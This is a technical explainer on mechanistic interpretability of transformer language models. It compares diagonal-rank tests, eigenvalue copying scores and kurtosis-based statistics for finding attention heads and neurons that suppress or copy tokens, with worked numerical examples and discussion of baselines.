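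To see how common this is, McDougall and colleagues looked at pairs of an attended token and the position attending to it in real text. In 42% of the pairs, the attended token was among the 10 most suppressed tokens but not the most suppressed. In 90% of those cases, the most suppressed token was related to the attended one. They counted two tokens as related if they differed by a capital, a leading space or a plural ending, shared a root (like "drive" and "driver"), or were linked by a split like the one in "Berkeley".

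The 90% therefore applies to the 42.00%, or about 38% of all the pairs. If these are the same pairs as in the 78.24% figure, the attended token ranked first in about 36%. A test that accepted only rank 1 would then miss at least as many cases of suppression as it found. McDougall and colleagues suggest that "semantic copy suppression" is a better name for what the head does. However, they wrote the rules for relatedness after inspecting these cases, so the 90% doesn't test the rules on new ones.

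Related tokens have similar vectors, so suppressing one inevitably suppresses the others to some extent. McDougall and colleagues don't think similarity fully explains the effect, because the cosine between the attended token and its most suppressed relative averaged only 0.520. As a rough check, the idealised head would suppress a relative at that cosine more than the attended token only if the relative's vector were more than 1/0.520, or 1.92, times as long. It seems unlikely that "prison" and "prisons" differ that much in length, let alone that the relative is regularly the longer one. A head that simply reversed its input would therefore produce fewer of these cases than L10H7 does.

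This may be partly because the head projects the residual stream down to 64 dimensions. Two tokens with a cosine of 0.520 in the full residual stream can become nearly parallel if the projection drops the dimensions in which they differ. Their effective embeddings could also be more alike than their raw ones. Either would make the head respond to a word rather than to one of its spellings. The exceptions fit this explanation, since "of", "the" and "its" each escape suppression in several forms.

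The test can account for related tokens by grouping the vocabulary into families. Tokens belong to the same family if they share a root, ignoring spaces and capitalization. For each token t, the test then records the rank closest to the bottom that any member of t's family reaches in column t. Larger families are more likely to reach the bottom 10 by chance, but the effect is small. If six tokens are placed at random in a column of 50,257, the chance that at least one lands in the bottom 10 is about 0.12%.

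Families matter more in models with large vocabularies. Elhelo and Geva list 3 tokens for "love" in GPT-2, 5 in Pythia, and 11 in Llama 3.1, where they include German, French, Italian and Spanish equivalents. If a head in Llama 3.1 suppressed all 11 equally, one of them could rank 11th from the bottom of its own column and fail a bottom-10 test, even though the head had not lowered the logit of any unrelated word. For this reason, Elhelo and Geva use wider cutoffs for Llama 3.1 than for the other models.

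### What to compare the score with

A head's score should be compared with those of other trained heads, because even an average trained head scores well above chance. *Interpretability in the Wild* (2022), which identified L10H7 and a head in the last layer as suppressors in sentences of the Mary-and-John type, describes a test much like the diagonal test with a cutoff of 5. The researchers took the residual stream at the position of a name just after the first MLP, multiplied it by the negative of the head's output-value matrix, and checked whether the name's logit was among the five highest. Over 1,000 samples, the name was in the top five 98% of the time for the two suppressing heads and 12% for an average head.

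That 12% average is about a thousand times what chance would give. If it covers all 144 heads, the two suppressing heads account for less than 1.5 points of it, so other heads must also have weights that suppress some names. Because almost any head could score far above chance, a score like L10H7's 84.70% should be compared with the scores of all the other heads in the model. The whole distribution is more useful than the average because it shows whether the head scores well above the rest or is only the highest of many similar scores.

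Elhelo and Geva's counts allow such a comparison in larger models. Two of their 20 relations, one for common words and one for names, link a token to itself, so the suppressive variants of these two in effect test the diagonal on samples of tokens. The samples contain 432 to 450 common words and 113 to 134 names, depending on the tokenizer. Their 15% threshold applies here too, but the token's own logit has to fall further than any other or, in Llama 3.1, be among the three that fall furthest. The test for copying heads is the same with the sign reversed.

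| Model | Heads that copy words | Heads that suppress words | Heads that copy names | Heads that suppress names |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 XL | 35 | 8 | 71 | 23 |
| Phi-2 | 15 | 7 | 25 | 9 |
| Pythia 6.9B | 11 | 5 | 27 | 9 |
| Pythia 12B | 9 | 7 | 23 | 7 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 2 | 0 | 3 | 3 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 1 | 2 | 14 | 8 |

GPT-2 XL has 1,200 heads, so fewer than 1% suppress common words by this standard. Nearly three times as many heads suppress names, and a score over the whole vocabulary might miss some of those heads. The counts for Llama 3.1 may be low because its heads suppress less, or because a cutoff of three is too strict for a vocabulary with so many forms of each word.

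To test whether their scores reflected similarities between embeddings rather than what the heads had learned, Elhelo and Geva replaced each head's output-value matrix with Gaussian noise that had the same mean and spread as the real matrices in its layer. Across all their relations, 5 of the 1,200 random matrices in GPT-2 XL passed the 15% threshold, compared with 250 real heads. No random matrix passed in the other five models.

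The random matrices act on every dimension of the residual stream, while a real head acts on only a few dozen, so the match is imperfect. A closer match is W_O W_V R, where R is a random rotation of the residual stream. The rotated head has the same strength and writes in the same directions as the original, but reads from random ones. If it still scores well, the score doesn't depend on what the head reads.

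It also helps to compute W_U E, which leaves out the head. If its diagonal entries are mostly the highest in their columns, the effective embeddings point along the tokens' own unembedding vectors, and a head that only erases its input would pass the diagonal test. If they are not, a head that passes must be converting one representation of a token into the negative of a different representation of the same token.

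Another common control is to shuffle the token labels, replacing the entry for token t in column t with the entry for a randomly assigned token. This gives useful baselines for the sign and the mean, which are the share of negative entries in M and the mean of all its entries. The control is unnecessary for the ranks because a randomly assigned row is equally likely to hold any rank, so the expected share in the bottom 10 is 10/50,257 for every head.

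Shuffling within groups of similar tokens is more informative. If the shuffle replaces each name with another name and the share in the bottom 10 hardly falls, then attending to "John" must lower the logit of "Mary" about as much as the logit of "John". In that case, the head is suppressing names in general rather than the name it attends to. Shuffling within groups of tokens whose unembedding vectors have similar lengths also tests whether long vectors alone produce the low ranks.

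## Testing a head by the signs of its eigenvalues

The diagonal test examines each token separately, but a head may also act on tokens as groups. For example, it may lower the logits of plural nouns whenever it attends to one. Eigenvalues can reveal this because they describe what a head does to combinations of tokens.

### The copying score

Let v be a list with one number for each token in the vocabulary. On the input side of M, v stands for a mixture of tokens. On the output side, it stands for a pattern of logit changes. If

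M v = λ v

for some number λ, then v is an eigenvector of M and λ is its eigenvalue. The head turns the mixture into the same pattern of logit changes, multiplied by λ. If λ is 2, the pattern comes back twice as large. If λ is −2, it comes back twice as large with every sign reversed, so the tokens with positive entries in v lose and those with negative entries gain.

Elhage and colleagues suggest thinking of an eigenvector as two sets of tokens, because most eigenvectors have both positive and negative entries. One set might contain singular words and the other plural words. With a positive eigenvalue, tokens in each set raise the logits of their own set and lower those of the other, while a negative eigenvalue reverses both effects.

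The copying score combines all the eigenvalues into one number:

copying score = Σ λ_i / Σ |λ_i|

The score is 1 if all the nonzero eigenvalues are real and positive, and −1 if they are all real and negative. When all the eigenvalues are real, the negative ones contribute (1 − score)/2 of the sum of their absolute values, so a score of −0.2 means they contribute 60%.

The formula for this score weights eigenvalues by size, so a head with eigenvalues 10, −1, −1 and −1 scores 7/13, or +0.54, even though three of the four are negative. *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models* instead describes the score as the number of positive real eigenvalues, which doesn't match the formula. The score's name is also easy to confuse with the "copy score" in *LLM Circuit Analyses Are Consistent Across Training and Scale* (2024), which tests whether a head copies names and doesn't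 use eigenvalues.

In a one-layer model with 12 heads and no MLP layers, Elhage and colleagues found that 10 were copying to a significant degree by this measure, which matched their impression from reading the weights. In a two-layer model, they looked at induction heads, which find an earlier occurrence of the current token and copy whatever followed it. All of these heads had strongly positive eigenvalues.

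Elhage and colleagues had doubts about the score, partly because they found it hard to decide what should count as copying. In slightly larger models, they often saw heads that copy a mixture of gender, number and tense from nearby words. These heads help the model choose pronouns and verb forms, but they don't copy individual tokens. Elhage and colleagues also point out that a matrix with only positive eigenvalues can still lower some tokens' own logits, so they treat positive eigenvalues as strong evidence that a head is "copying on average", but not as proof.

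By the same reasoning, a score near −1 is evidence that a head, on average, reverses what it reads. Bhargav and Gu (2024) describe an example in *Interpreting Affine Recurrence Learning in GPT-style Transformers*. They trained a three-layer transformer on sequences in which each vector is a fixed multiple of the one before plus a constant. The first layer makes a rough prediction by adding between 2.1 and 2.5 times the previous vector, which overshoots. The heads in the last layer then subtract vectors similar to the current one. Their output-value circuits look like the negative of the identity matrix, and they count as negative copying heads by their eigenvalue scores.

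A head that only subtracts a projection P of its input can get the same score. With raw embeddings in a tied model, M = −W_U P W_Uᵀ is symmetric and has no positive eigenvalues, so the score is exactly −1.

### Computing it from a 64-by-64 matrix

Finding the eigenvalues of a matrix with 50,257 rows and columns directly would be very slow. Elhage and colleagues avoid this by reversing the order of M's two narrow factors, A = W_U W_O and B = W_V E. The nonzero eigenvalues of M = AB are the same as those of

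BA = W_V E W_U W_O

which has only 64 rows and columns in GPT-2 Small.

To see why, suppose ABv = λv, with λ not zero, and let w = Bv. Then

BAw = B(ABv) = B(λv) = λw

so λ is also an eigenvalue of BA. The vector w can't be zero, because then λv = Aw would be zero too. The same argument works in the other direction, and it gives the eigenvector of M as Aw. M's remaining eigenvalues, at least 50,193 of them, are zero and add nothing to either sum in the score.

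The product in the middle, E W_U, is a 768-by-768 matrix that doesn't depend on the head, so it only has to be computed once per model, which takes about 30 billion multiplications. Each head then needs about 41 million more, plus the eigenvalues of a small matrix, so a laptop can score all 144 heads quickly.

Reversing the factors preserves the eigenvalues and the trace, which is the sum of the diagonal entries, but it doesn't preserve the overall size of the matrix. Elhage and colleagues made this mistake in a software library, where they applied the same shortcut to the Frobenius norm, the square root of the sum of the squared entries. The error affected one diagram, about how heads in different layers combine, which they later corrected. The norm of M has its own shortcut:

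‖M‖² = trace(AᵀA BBᵀ)

Both AᵀA and BBᵀ are also 64-by-64.

*ReDeEP* (2024), which uses copying heads to detect when a model's answer departs from the documents it was given, treats the eigenvalues as requiring too much computation for large models. It instead estimates the balance of positive and negative eigenvalues from the trace, then calibrates the estimate with Gershgorin's theorem. By this theorem, every eigenvalue lies in a disc centred on one of the diagonal entries, with a radius equal to the sum of the absolute values of the other entries in that row. This is unlikely to help for a matrix as large as M. If a diagonal entry is −4 and the other 50,256 entries in its row have an average absolute value of 0.1, the disc has a radius of about 5,026 and doesn't determine the eigenvalue's sign. The estimate is also unnecessary, because the small matrix gives the exact eigenvalues with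 little computation.

### What the score adds to the diagonal

The eigenvalues of any square matrix sum to its trace:

Σ λ_i = Σ_t M_tt

The numerator of the copying score is therefore the mean diagonal entry times the number of tokens. If both measures use the same E and W_U, the copying score always has the same sign as the mean diagonal entry. For nearly every token in the vocabulary, L10H7's diagonal entry is among the lowest in its column, so its copying score is almost certainly negative, but we can't infer from these ranks how close the score is to −1.

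The denominator makes the score depend on how much the eigenvalues cancel. A head with eigenvalues −1 and −1 has a trace of −2 and a score of −1. A head with eigenvalues −10 and 8 also has a trace of −2, but its score is −2/18, or −0.11. Both heads have the same mean diagonal entry, but the second does far more copying and reversing, most of which cancels in the trace. *ReDeEP* uses only the trace, so it can't separate these two heads. A positive trace also doesn't show that most eigenvalues are positive. In the earlier example, the eigenvalues 10, −1, −1 and −1 have a positive sum even though three of the four are negative.

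Like the ranks in the diagonal test, the score ignores the head's overall strength, so the mean diagonal entry is worth reporting with it.

### Complex eigenvalues

M need not be symmetric, so some of its eigenvalues may be complex. Because M's entries are real, these come in pairs, a + bi and a − bi. Each pair corresponds to a plane in which the head rotates combinations of tokens into one another as well as scaling them. The pair adds 2a to the numerator, because the imaginary parts cancel, and 2√(a² + b²) to the denominator, where |λ| is the complex modulus.

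Rotation therefore moves the score towards 0. A head whose only nonzero eigenvalues are −1 + i and −1 − i has a score of −2/2.83, or −0.71, although both real parts are negative. A head with eigenvalues i and −i has a score of 0.

Successor heads, which *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models* also describes, have a clear function but can score 0. When such a head attends to "Monday", it raises the logit of "Tuesday". An idealised version would raise the logit of the next day by 1, with Monday following Sunday, and do nothing else. Its seven nonzero eigenvalues are evenly spaced around the unit circle in the complex plane, so they sum to 0. The diagonal is also zero, because no day affects its own logit.

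So a score near 0 can come from rotation or from positive and negative eigenvalues that cancel. Plotting the eigenvalues in the complex plane shows which. They lie away from the real axis if the cause is rotation, and along it on both sides of zero if the cause is cancellation.

### A perfect copying score with a suppressed token

Consider a vocabulary of two tokens and a head with

M = [[−1, −2], [3, 4]]

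The matrix [[−1, −2], [3, 4]] has trace 3 and determinant 2, so its eigenvalues are 1 and 2 and its copying score is +1. But the head promotes token 2 whichever token it attends to. The first column shows that attending to token 1 lowers token 1's logit by 1 and raises token 2's by 3, and the second shows that attending to token 2 changes them by −2 and +4. Centring the columns gives [[−2, −3], [2, 3]], which has eigenvalues 0 and 1, so the score is still +1.

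The eigenvectors explain how this can happen. They are (1, −1) for the eigenvalue 1 and (2, −3) for the eigenvalue 2, and the angle between them is only about 11 degrees. To express token 1 in terms of them, we have to subtract one from a multiple of the other:

(1, 0) = 3 (1, −1) − (2, −3)

The head leaves the first term unchanged and doubles the second, which gives

3 (1, −1) − 2 (2, −3) = (−1, 3)

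Both eigenvalues are positive, but the eigenvector that the head doubles has a minus sign in the sum of eigenvectors that represents token 1, and doubling it makes token 1's own entry negative.

If a symmetric matrix has only positive eigenvalues, its diagonal entries must be positive too. Its eigenvectors are orthogonal, so each diagonal entry is a weighted average of the eigenvalues, with no negative weights. *Coinductive guide to inductive transformer heads* (2023) concludes from real, positive eigenvalues that a head's output-value matrix is symmetric and positive definite, which would rule out suppressed tokens, but the example above shows that this doesn't follow.

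Reversing every sign in the example gives [[1, 2], [−3, −4]], which has a score of −1 even though attending to token 1 raises that token's logit. A head can therefore have a perfect suppression score without suppressing every token it attends to.

Trained heads can also have both positive and negative entries on their diagonals. In a small model that predicts Nietzsche's writing one character at a time, one head has a copying score of 0.615, while the next-highest score is 0.35. This head raises the logit of an opening bracket when it attends to one, but lowers the logit of a closing bracket when it attends to one.

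We can check how much the eigenvalues leave out by comparing the sum of their squared sizes with ‖M‖², the sum of the squared entries of M. The two sums are equal when the eigenvectors are at right angles, and otherwise the first is smaller. In the example, the first sum is 5 and ‖M‖² is 30, so the eigenvalues leave out most of what this head does.

### Negative eigenvalues without much suppression

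Now let the two tokens be "hot" and "cold", and take a head with

M = [[−0.2, 1], [1, −0.2]]

Attending to "hot" lowers its own logit by 0.2 and raises the logit of "cold" by 1. The eigenvalues are 0.8 and −1.2, so the copying score is −0.4/2, or −0.2. The head mainly promotes the opposite word, but the diagonal test indicates suppression even more strongly than the copying score does, because both diagonal entries are negative and each is the lowest in its column.

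The eigenvectors are (1, 1), which stands for what the two words share, and (1, −1), which stands for how they differ. The head roughly preserves the shared part, with a factor of 0.8, and reverses the difference, with a factor of −1.2. "Hot" is half the sum of the two eigenvectors, so the head turns it into

0.4 (1, 1) − 0.6 (1, −1) = (−0.2, 1)

A head that only suppresses would reverse the shared part as well. For example, [[−1, 0], [0, −1]] has an eigenvalue of −1 for both eigenvectors.

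With only two tokens, promoting one is the same as suppressing the other, so centring changes the score to −1. In a larger vocabulary the two are different, because raising the logit of "cold" also lowers the probability of every unrelated word. If the vocabulary consists of 50 such pairs and the head treats each pair the same way, the centred score is −0.21.

Real models contain heads of this kind, known as antonym heads, such as head 1 of layer 9 (L9H1) in Pythia-1B. On a list of 54 pairs of opposites, such as "true" and "false" or "north" and "south", it raises the opposite more than any other word on the list for a little over 60% of the words. Some of its errors are close, such as raising "soft" most for "loud", which the list pairs with "quiet". The largest eigenvalues of its output-value weights are close to −1, as if the head reversed the corresponding directions without stretching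 them.

Antonym heads appear in 11 of the 13 models checked, which have up to about 3 billion parameters, and most of these heads have similar eigenvalues. The negative eigenvalues plausibly reverse meanings, as in the two-token example, but this is unproven because an attempt to confirm it by altering the corresponding directions was inconclusive.

A head can also raise the logits of opposites while visibly lowering those of the words it attends to, as head 3 of layer 15 in Pythia-2.8B does. We can't tell from a negative score which effect is larger, so we need to compare the diagonal entry in each column with the highest entry. In the "hot" column, these are −0.2 and 1, so the head promotes the opposite five times as strongly as it suppresses "hot".

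### Why single eigenvalues are hard to read

Labeling each of a head's eigenvectors with the tokens it copies or suppresses would be useful, but it is difficult when the eigenvectors are nearly parallel. In the example with a perfect copying score, we can infer little about either token from an eigenvalue, because each token is a small difference between two large terms.

The lengths of token vectors also distort this test. An eigenvector of M has the form W_U W_O w, so its entry for token t is the dot product of t's unembedding vector with W_O w. Tokens with long unembedding vectors therefore tend to have the largest entries in every eigenvector, whatever the head does. A diagonal entry involves only one token, so we can divide it by the lengths of that token's two vectors. An eigenvalue involves the whole vocabulary, so no single length would correct it. Rescaling all the rows and columns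 of M first would produce a different matrix with different eigenvalues.

Long vectors can also reverse the sign of the score. The score has the same sign as the mean diagonal entry, and a few extreme tokens can dominate that mean.

### Negative eigenvalues in the attention matrix

Some researchers apply the same analysis to the query-key circuit, where a negative eigenvalue has a different meaning. Ignoring biases and a constant factor, a token with vector x gives a token with vector y the attention score

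xᵀ W_Qᵀ W_K y

before softmax turns the scores into attention weights. A negative eigenvalue here can lower a token's attention to similar tokens. It doesn't lower any logit. For instance, *Emergence of Minimal Circuits for Indirect Object Identification in Attention-Only Transformers* (2025) reports a score of −0.65 for a query-key matrix in a model with one layer and two heads, and takes it as a sign of inhibited attention. Its label for the score, the "fraction of positive eigenvalues", is misleading, since a fraction can't be negative.

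Head 5 of layer 1 in GPT-2 Small (L1H5) shows the difference. It attends from "red" to "green" and "blue", but not to other occurrences of "red". If the text contains no other word from the same category, it attends to the marker that opens the text. The usual explanation starts by splitting W_Qᵀ W_K into a symmetric part S and an antisymmetric part. The antisymmetric part adds nothing to a token's score for itself, which is therefore

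xᵀ S x = Σ λ_i (p_i · x)²

where the λ_i are the eigenvalues of S and the p_i are its eigenvectors, scaled to length 1. Each negative eigenvalue lowers this sum, so a token whose vector lies mostly along those eigenvectors gives itself a low score.

Migliarini, who proposed this explanation, reported that 33 of 64 eigenvalues were negative. But *On attention heads and bilinear forms* (O'Desky, 2026) shows that S has 128 nonzero eigenvalues, 64 positive and 64 negative. Migliarini's 33 are the negative ones among the 64 largest in absolute value. O'Desky found the same even split in all 9,512 heads of 14 models. He also proved that the split follows from how attention heads are built, provided the query and key matrices together read 128 independent directions.

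A head with only one query direction and one key direction shows where the split comes from. If both directions are vectors of length 1 and the cosine between them is c, two eigenvalues of S are (c + 1)/2 and (c − 1)/2, and the rest are zero. One of the two is positive and the other is negative unless the directions are parallel or opposite.

The number of negative eigenvalues therefore can't explain why L1H5 avoids repeated tokens when other heads don't, but their sizes and their alignment with the token vectors still could. Shrinking the negative eigenvalues makes tokens attend to themselves more, but the formula guarantees this for any head.

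O'Desky's theorem also applies to the output-value circuit. M is also a product that passes through 64 dimensions, so its symmetric part will almost always have 64 positive and 64 negative eigenvalues. This is true of both copying and suppressing heads, so counting the signs of those eigenvalues cannot tell them apart. The copying score avoids this problem because it uses the eigenvalues of M itself.

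Copy suppression needs a positive match in the query-key circuit and a negative output-value circuit. Bhargav and Gu's last-layer heads have this combination. The heads' query-key circuits resemble the identity matrix, and replacing five of them with low-rank approximations of the identity didn't raise the model's error.

### Setting a baseline

To interpret a score such as −0.2, we need to know what an untrained head would score. The simplest baseline keeps the model's E and W_U but replaces W_V and W_O with random Gaussian matrices of the same shapes. Repeating this a thousand times gives a distribution of baseline scores. The variance of the random weights doesn't matter, because the score doesn't depend on their overall scale. If the LayerNorm weights differ between layers, each layer needs its own distribution.

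The distribution is centred on 0, because a random W_O is as likely as its negative, and reversing its sign reverses the score. The width depends on the embeddings. Elhage and colleagues observed that the output-value circuits of their untrained models had eigenvalues much like those of a matrix with independent Gaussian entries. For a 64-by-64 matrix of that kind whose entries have standard deviation 1, the trace has a standard deviation of √64 = 8. The eigenvalues spread roughly evenly over a disc of radius 8, so their average size is about 5.3 and their sizes sum to about 341. The score then has a standard deviation of about 8/341, or 0.023, so a score of −0.2 would be far outside the range expected by chance.

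The embeddings of a trained model can make the distribution much wider. If a single direction dominated E W_U, the small matrix would have only one large eigenvalue, and even a random head would score close to 1 or −1. Centring the unembedding removes one possible cause, a term built from the average token vector and the average unembedding vector, but others may remain. The baseline should therefore use the real embeddings rather than a formula.

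Two studies of attention show why a baseline can matter. O'Desky measured how much of each query-key matrix is symmetric and compared it with random products of the same shape. The expected share for these products is 1/2 + 1/(2N), where N is the length of the residual stream vector. Depending on the model, between 76% and 99% of the trained heads exceeded this, so training does favour symmetry even though it doesn't cause the even split of signs. *Transient Reserves, Sink Dampers, and the Failure of Eigenvalue Reasoning* (2026) examines the matrices of attention weights, in which no position can attend to a later one. This constraint alone makes each matrix's eigenvalues equal to its diagonal entries, so the study reports its measurements relative to random matrices under the same constraint.

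As with the diagonal test, we also need the scores of the model's other heads to tell whether a head is unusual.

### When to use it instead of the diagonal

The copying score works well as a first pass over a large model because it uses only one small matrix per head. It may also detect heads that suppress a property such as plural number, or that spread their effect over many spellings of a word. These heads can fail to meet the diagonal test's rank cutoff even though their eigenvalues are mostly negative.

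Only the eigenvalue test, of the two, makes sense for W_O W_V without the embeddings. Elhage and colleagues note that the coordinates of the residual stream have no special meaning, since we could rotate them and adjust the weights to match without changing the model's behaviour. Such a rotation would change the individual diagonal entries of W_O W_V but not its eigenvalues. Elhage and colleagues also noticed large negative eigenvalues in this matrix, which made them suspect that some heads delete information.

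The diagonal is better evidence of copy suppression than the signs of the eigenvalues. It shows which tokens a head suppresses and how many, and we can correct each entry for the lengths of the token's vectors. If a head has a strongly negative score but few of its diagonal entries rank near the bottom of their columns, it may be promoting opposites, which we can check by examining the highest entries in those columns.

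## Testing a neuron by its output weights

The test for a neuron uses the list W_U w_out, which has one entry per vocabulary token, instead of a head's matrix M. Gurnee and colleagues classify neurons by how the entries in this list are distributed. A suppression neuron's list has a few entries far below all the others.

The test is meant for ordinary neurons, which apply a nonlinear function to a single dot product. In GPT-2 and Pythia this function is GELU, which never falls below about −0.17. Any strong activation is therefore positive, so a negative entry in the list means the neuron lowers the corresponding logit whenever it fires strongly. This doesn't hold for gated neurons, whose activations can be strongly negative.

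### The procedure

First fold the normalisation into the unembedding and centre it, as for heads. Then, for each token t with unembedding vector u_t, compute the cosine

c_t = (u_t · w_out) / (‖u_t‖ ‖w_out‖)

For a vocabulary of n tokens, the mean and variance of the list are

μ = (1/n) Σ c_t

σ² = (1/n) Σ (c_t − μ)²

and its skew and kurtosis are

skew = (1/n) Σ ((c_t − μ)/σ)³

kurtosis = (1/n) Σ ((c_t − μ)/σ)⁴

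Cubing a deviation keeps its sign, so the skew is negative when the extreme values lie on the low side. Kurtosis uses the fourth power, which discards the sign and gives extreme values more weight. A token 10 standard deviations from the mean adds 10,000 times as much to the kurtosis as a token one standard deviation away.

A neuron with high kurtosis is a suppression neuron if its skew is negative and a prediction neuron if its skew is positive. Gurnee and colleagues also describe partition neurons, which have high variance and raise the logits of one large part of the vocabulary while lowering those of the rest. One in GPT-2 Medium raises the logits of tokens that begin with a space and lowers those of tokens that don't.

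The skew and kurtosis don't depend on the length of w_out, so neither measures how strongly a neuron acts. The variance of the cosines doesn't depend on it either, but the variance of the logit effects, W_U w_out, does. Gurnee and colleagues use the variance of the logit effects to describe partition neurons. Doubling w_out quadruples this variance, so a neuron can have a high variance just because its output weights are large.

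Kurtosis has two conventions. By the formula above, a Gaussian has a kurtosis of 3, the value Gurnee and colleagues give. Avrahamy and colleagues subtract 3, so a Gaussian scores 0, and call the result excess kurtosis. SciPy, a common scientific computing library, also subtracts 3 by default. A cutoff of 10 in the first convention is 7 in the second. The numbers below use the first convention unless labelled as excess.

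### Examples with 1,000 tokens

Suppose a neuron's cosine is −0.3 with ten tokens and 0 with the other 990. The mean is −0.003 and the standard deviation is 0.02985. The ten tokens lie 9.95 standard deviations below the mean, and the others lie 0.1 above it. The skew is therefore

(10 × (−9.95)³ + 990 × 0.1³) / 1,000 ≈ −9.85

and the kurtosis is

(10 × 9.95⁴ + 990 × 0.1⁴) / 1,000 ≈ 98

The ten tokens are 1% of the vocabulary but account for 99% of the variance. The table compares this neuron with three others.

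| Cosines | Variance | Skew | Kurtosis |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 at −0.3, 990 at 0 | 0.0009 | −9.85 | 98 |
| 10 at +0.3, 990 at 0 | 0.0009 | +9.85 | 98 |
| 10 at −0.3, 10 at +0.3, 980 at 0 | 0.0018 | 0 | 50 |
| 500 at −0.1, 500 at +0.1 | 0.01 | 0 | 1 |

The neuron in the third row suppresses ten tokens as strongly as the one in the first row, but it also promotes ten others, so the two tails cancel and its skew is near zero. If it promoted twelve tokens instead of ten, its skew would be about +0.6, and the test would label it a prediction neuron. Looking at both ends of the list is therefore worthwhile for any neuron with high kurtosis and a skew near zero.

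The last row is an idealised partition neuron. Its kurtosis of 1 is the lowest possible value, because every token is exactly one standard deviation from the mean. Its variance is about 11 times that of the first neuron, although its effect on any one token is a third as large. A partition can also be unequal. If a third of the tokens fall and the rest rise by the same amount, the skew is −0.71 and the kurtosis is 1.5. A negative skew alone therefore does not indicate suppression in the narrow sense of lowering a small set of tokens.

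### How the size of the suppressed set affects the score

If a share p of the tokens have the same negative cosine and the rest have a cosine of 0, then

skew = −(1 − 2p) / √(p(1 − p))

kurtosis = 1 / (p(1 − p)) − 3

Neither formula includes the size of the cosine. By these formulas, the smaller the suppressed set, the higher the kurtosis. Suppressing ten of the 1,000 tokens gives a kurtosis of 98, and suppressing 100 gives 8.1. At 21% of the vocabulary, the kurtosis is 3, the same as for a Gaussian.

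This changes once the remaining tokens have realistic values. The cosine between a random direction and a fixed vector in d dimensions has a standard deviation of about 1/√d, which is 0.03 for GPT-2 Medium's 1,024 dimensions. Suppose the unaffected tokens' cosines follow a Gaussian with this spread, and the suppressed tokens' cosines are −0.3, about ten standard deviations below the mean. With GPT-2's vocabulary of 50,257 tokens, the scores are as follows.

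| Suppressed tokens | Skew | Kurtosis |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | −0.02 | 3.2 |
| 20 | −0.36 | 6.5 |
| 100 | −1.5 | 15.9 |
| 500 | −3.4 | 25.3 |
| 5,000 | −2.2 | 6.8 |

The kurtosis now peaks when the neuron suppresses about 1% of the vocabulary. If it suppresses fewer tokens, the background dominates the average, and if it suppresses many more, those tokens are no longer exceptional. In this example, the kurtosis exceeds 10 only if the neuron suppresses between 45 and about 3,300 tokens.

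The test therefore suits some sets of tokens better than others. Gurnee and colleagues found neurons in GPT-2 Medium that raise or lower the integers from 1700 to 2050, which mostly represent years. There are 351 such integers, and some have separate tokens with and without a leading space, so the set is large enough for a high score. The ten digits, with and without a space, make up only about 20 tokens. A neuron that suppressed them would score 6.5 at a cosine of −0.3 and 13.6 at −0.4. A low kurtosis is therefore weak evidence that a neuron doesn't suppress a very small set, such as the digits or the even smaller set of one word's spellings.

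### High kurtosis from odd tokens

If one token in a list of 1,000 cosines is at −0.3 and the rest are exactly 0, the kurtosis is 998, the highest possible for a list of that length. With GPT-2's vocabulary, if the other cosines follow a Gaussian distribution, one token has to lie about 25 standard deviations from the mean to raise the kurtosis above 10. If that distribution has a standard deviation of 0.03, the token's cosine has to be about −0.74. At that value w_out points largely away from the token's vector, so the neuron probably suppresses that token.

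With dot products, a glitch token can do this much more easily. If its unembedding vector is five times as long as the others, a cosine of about −0.15 is enough. Using cosines removes this effect of vector length.

Cosines don't help if many odd tokens share a direction. Developers sometimes add rows to W_U that correspond to no token, to round the vocabulary up to a convenient size. If training gives a hundred such rows nearly the same vector, a neuron whose output weights point opposite to that vector will look like a suppression neuron, although it suppresses no token that can occur in text. These rows should be deleted before computing any statistics.

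A simple check is to recompute the kurtosis without the most extreme token, then without the ten most extreme. If the kurtosis drops sharply after the first deletion, the score reflects one token rather than a set. If it falls gradually, many tokens contribute.

### Reading the token list

Shuffling the token labels doesn't change the variance, skew or kurtosis. A neuron that lowers the logits of 300 unrelated tokens can therefore get the same score as one that lowers the logits of 300 year tokens. These statistics are useful for choosing neurons to examine, but determining whether a neuron suppresses a coherent set requires looking at the tokens.

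The first step is to sort the tokens by cosine and read the lowest 50 or so. Gurnee and colleagues made this more systematic with several hundred automated tests, each for a property such as being in capitals or containing a digit. For each property, they measured how much the variance falls when the tokens are divided into those that have it and those that don't:

reduction = 1 − ((1 − β) σ₀² + β σ₁²) / σ²

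Here β is the share of tokens that have the property, σ₁² is the variance among them, σ₀² is the variance among the others, and σ² is the variance of the whole list.

In the first example, suppose all ten suppressed tokens contain an open parenthesis and no other token does. Both groups have zero variance, so the reduction is 1. If 20 tokens contain an open parenthesis and the neuron suppresses only ten of them, the reduction falls to about 0.5. It is also about 0.5 if only five of the ten suppressed tokens contain an open parenthesis and no other token does. The reduction is therefore lower when a description is too broad or too narrow.

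When someone tries several hundred properties on one neuron, the best one may fit fairly well by chance. Repeating the search with shuffled token labels shows how good a chance fit can be. A person reading the list has a similar problem, because it is easy to find a theme in 50 words after seeing them. One remedy is to write the description from every second token in the tail and check whether it also fits the tokens left out.

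The list can also show that a suppression neuron rarely matters, for example because it lowers only the logits of computer code fragments that were already unlikely to come next in English text.

### Where the neurons are

Gurnee and colleagues computed these statistics for every neuron in five 24-layer models with the GPT-2 Medium architecture, trained from different random starting weights. Prediction neurons become increasingly common after about the halfway point, until a sudden shift at the very end of the network to a much larger number of suppression neurons. All five models show this pattern, so it doesn't depend on a single training run. It also doesn't depend on tied embeddings, since the five Pythia models, which don't have them, show largely the same pattern.

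Individual neurons also recur between training runs. Gurnee and colleagues compared activations over 100 million tokens and looked for neurons with a close match in the other four models. They called a neuron universal if its average best correlation exceeded a random baseline by more than 0.5. Only 1,253 of the 98,304 neurons in one model were universal, but almost all the universal neurons in the later layers were prediction, suppression or partition neurons. Most neurons with a high kurtosis could still be specific to one model.

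Several neurons often affect the same set of tokens. For example, the model has some neurons that raise the logits of year tokens and others that lower them. Gurnee and colleagues suggest that such neurons make partly independent errors and together give a more reliable estimate than any one alone. If so, we can infer little about the layer's total effect on years from the list for a single suppression neuron, because that effect also depends on the neurons that promote years.

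Lad, Lee and colleagues (2024), in *The Remarkable Robustness of LLMs*, extended the count to 16 models from the GPT-2, Pythia, Phi, Llama 3.2 and Qwen 2.5 families. Prediction neurons again appear around the midpoint. They are most common at about 85% of the model's depth (around layer 20 of 24), after which suppression neurons outnumber them. Llama and Qwen have gated neurons, so for those two families the counts describe the shape of the output weights but don't show whether the neurons raise or lower the tokens in the tail.

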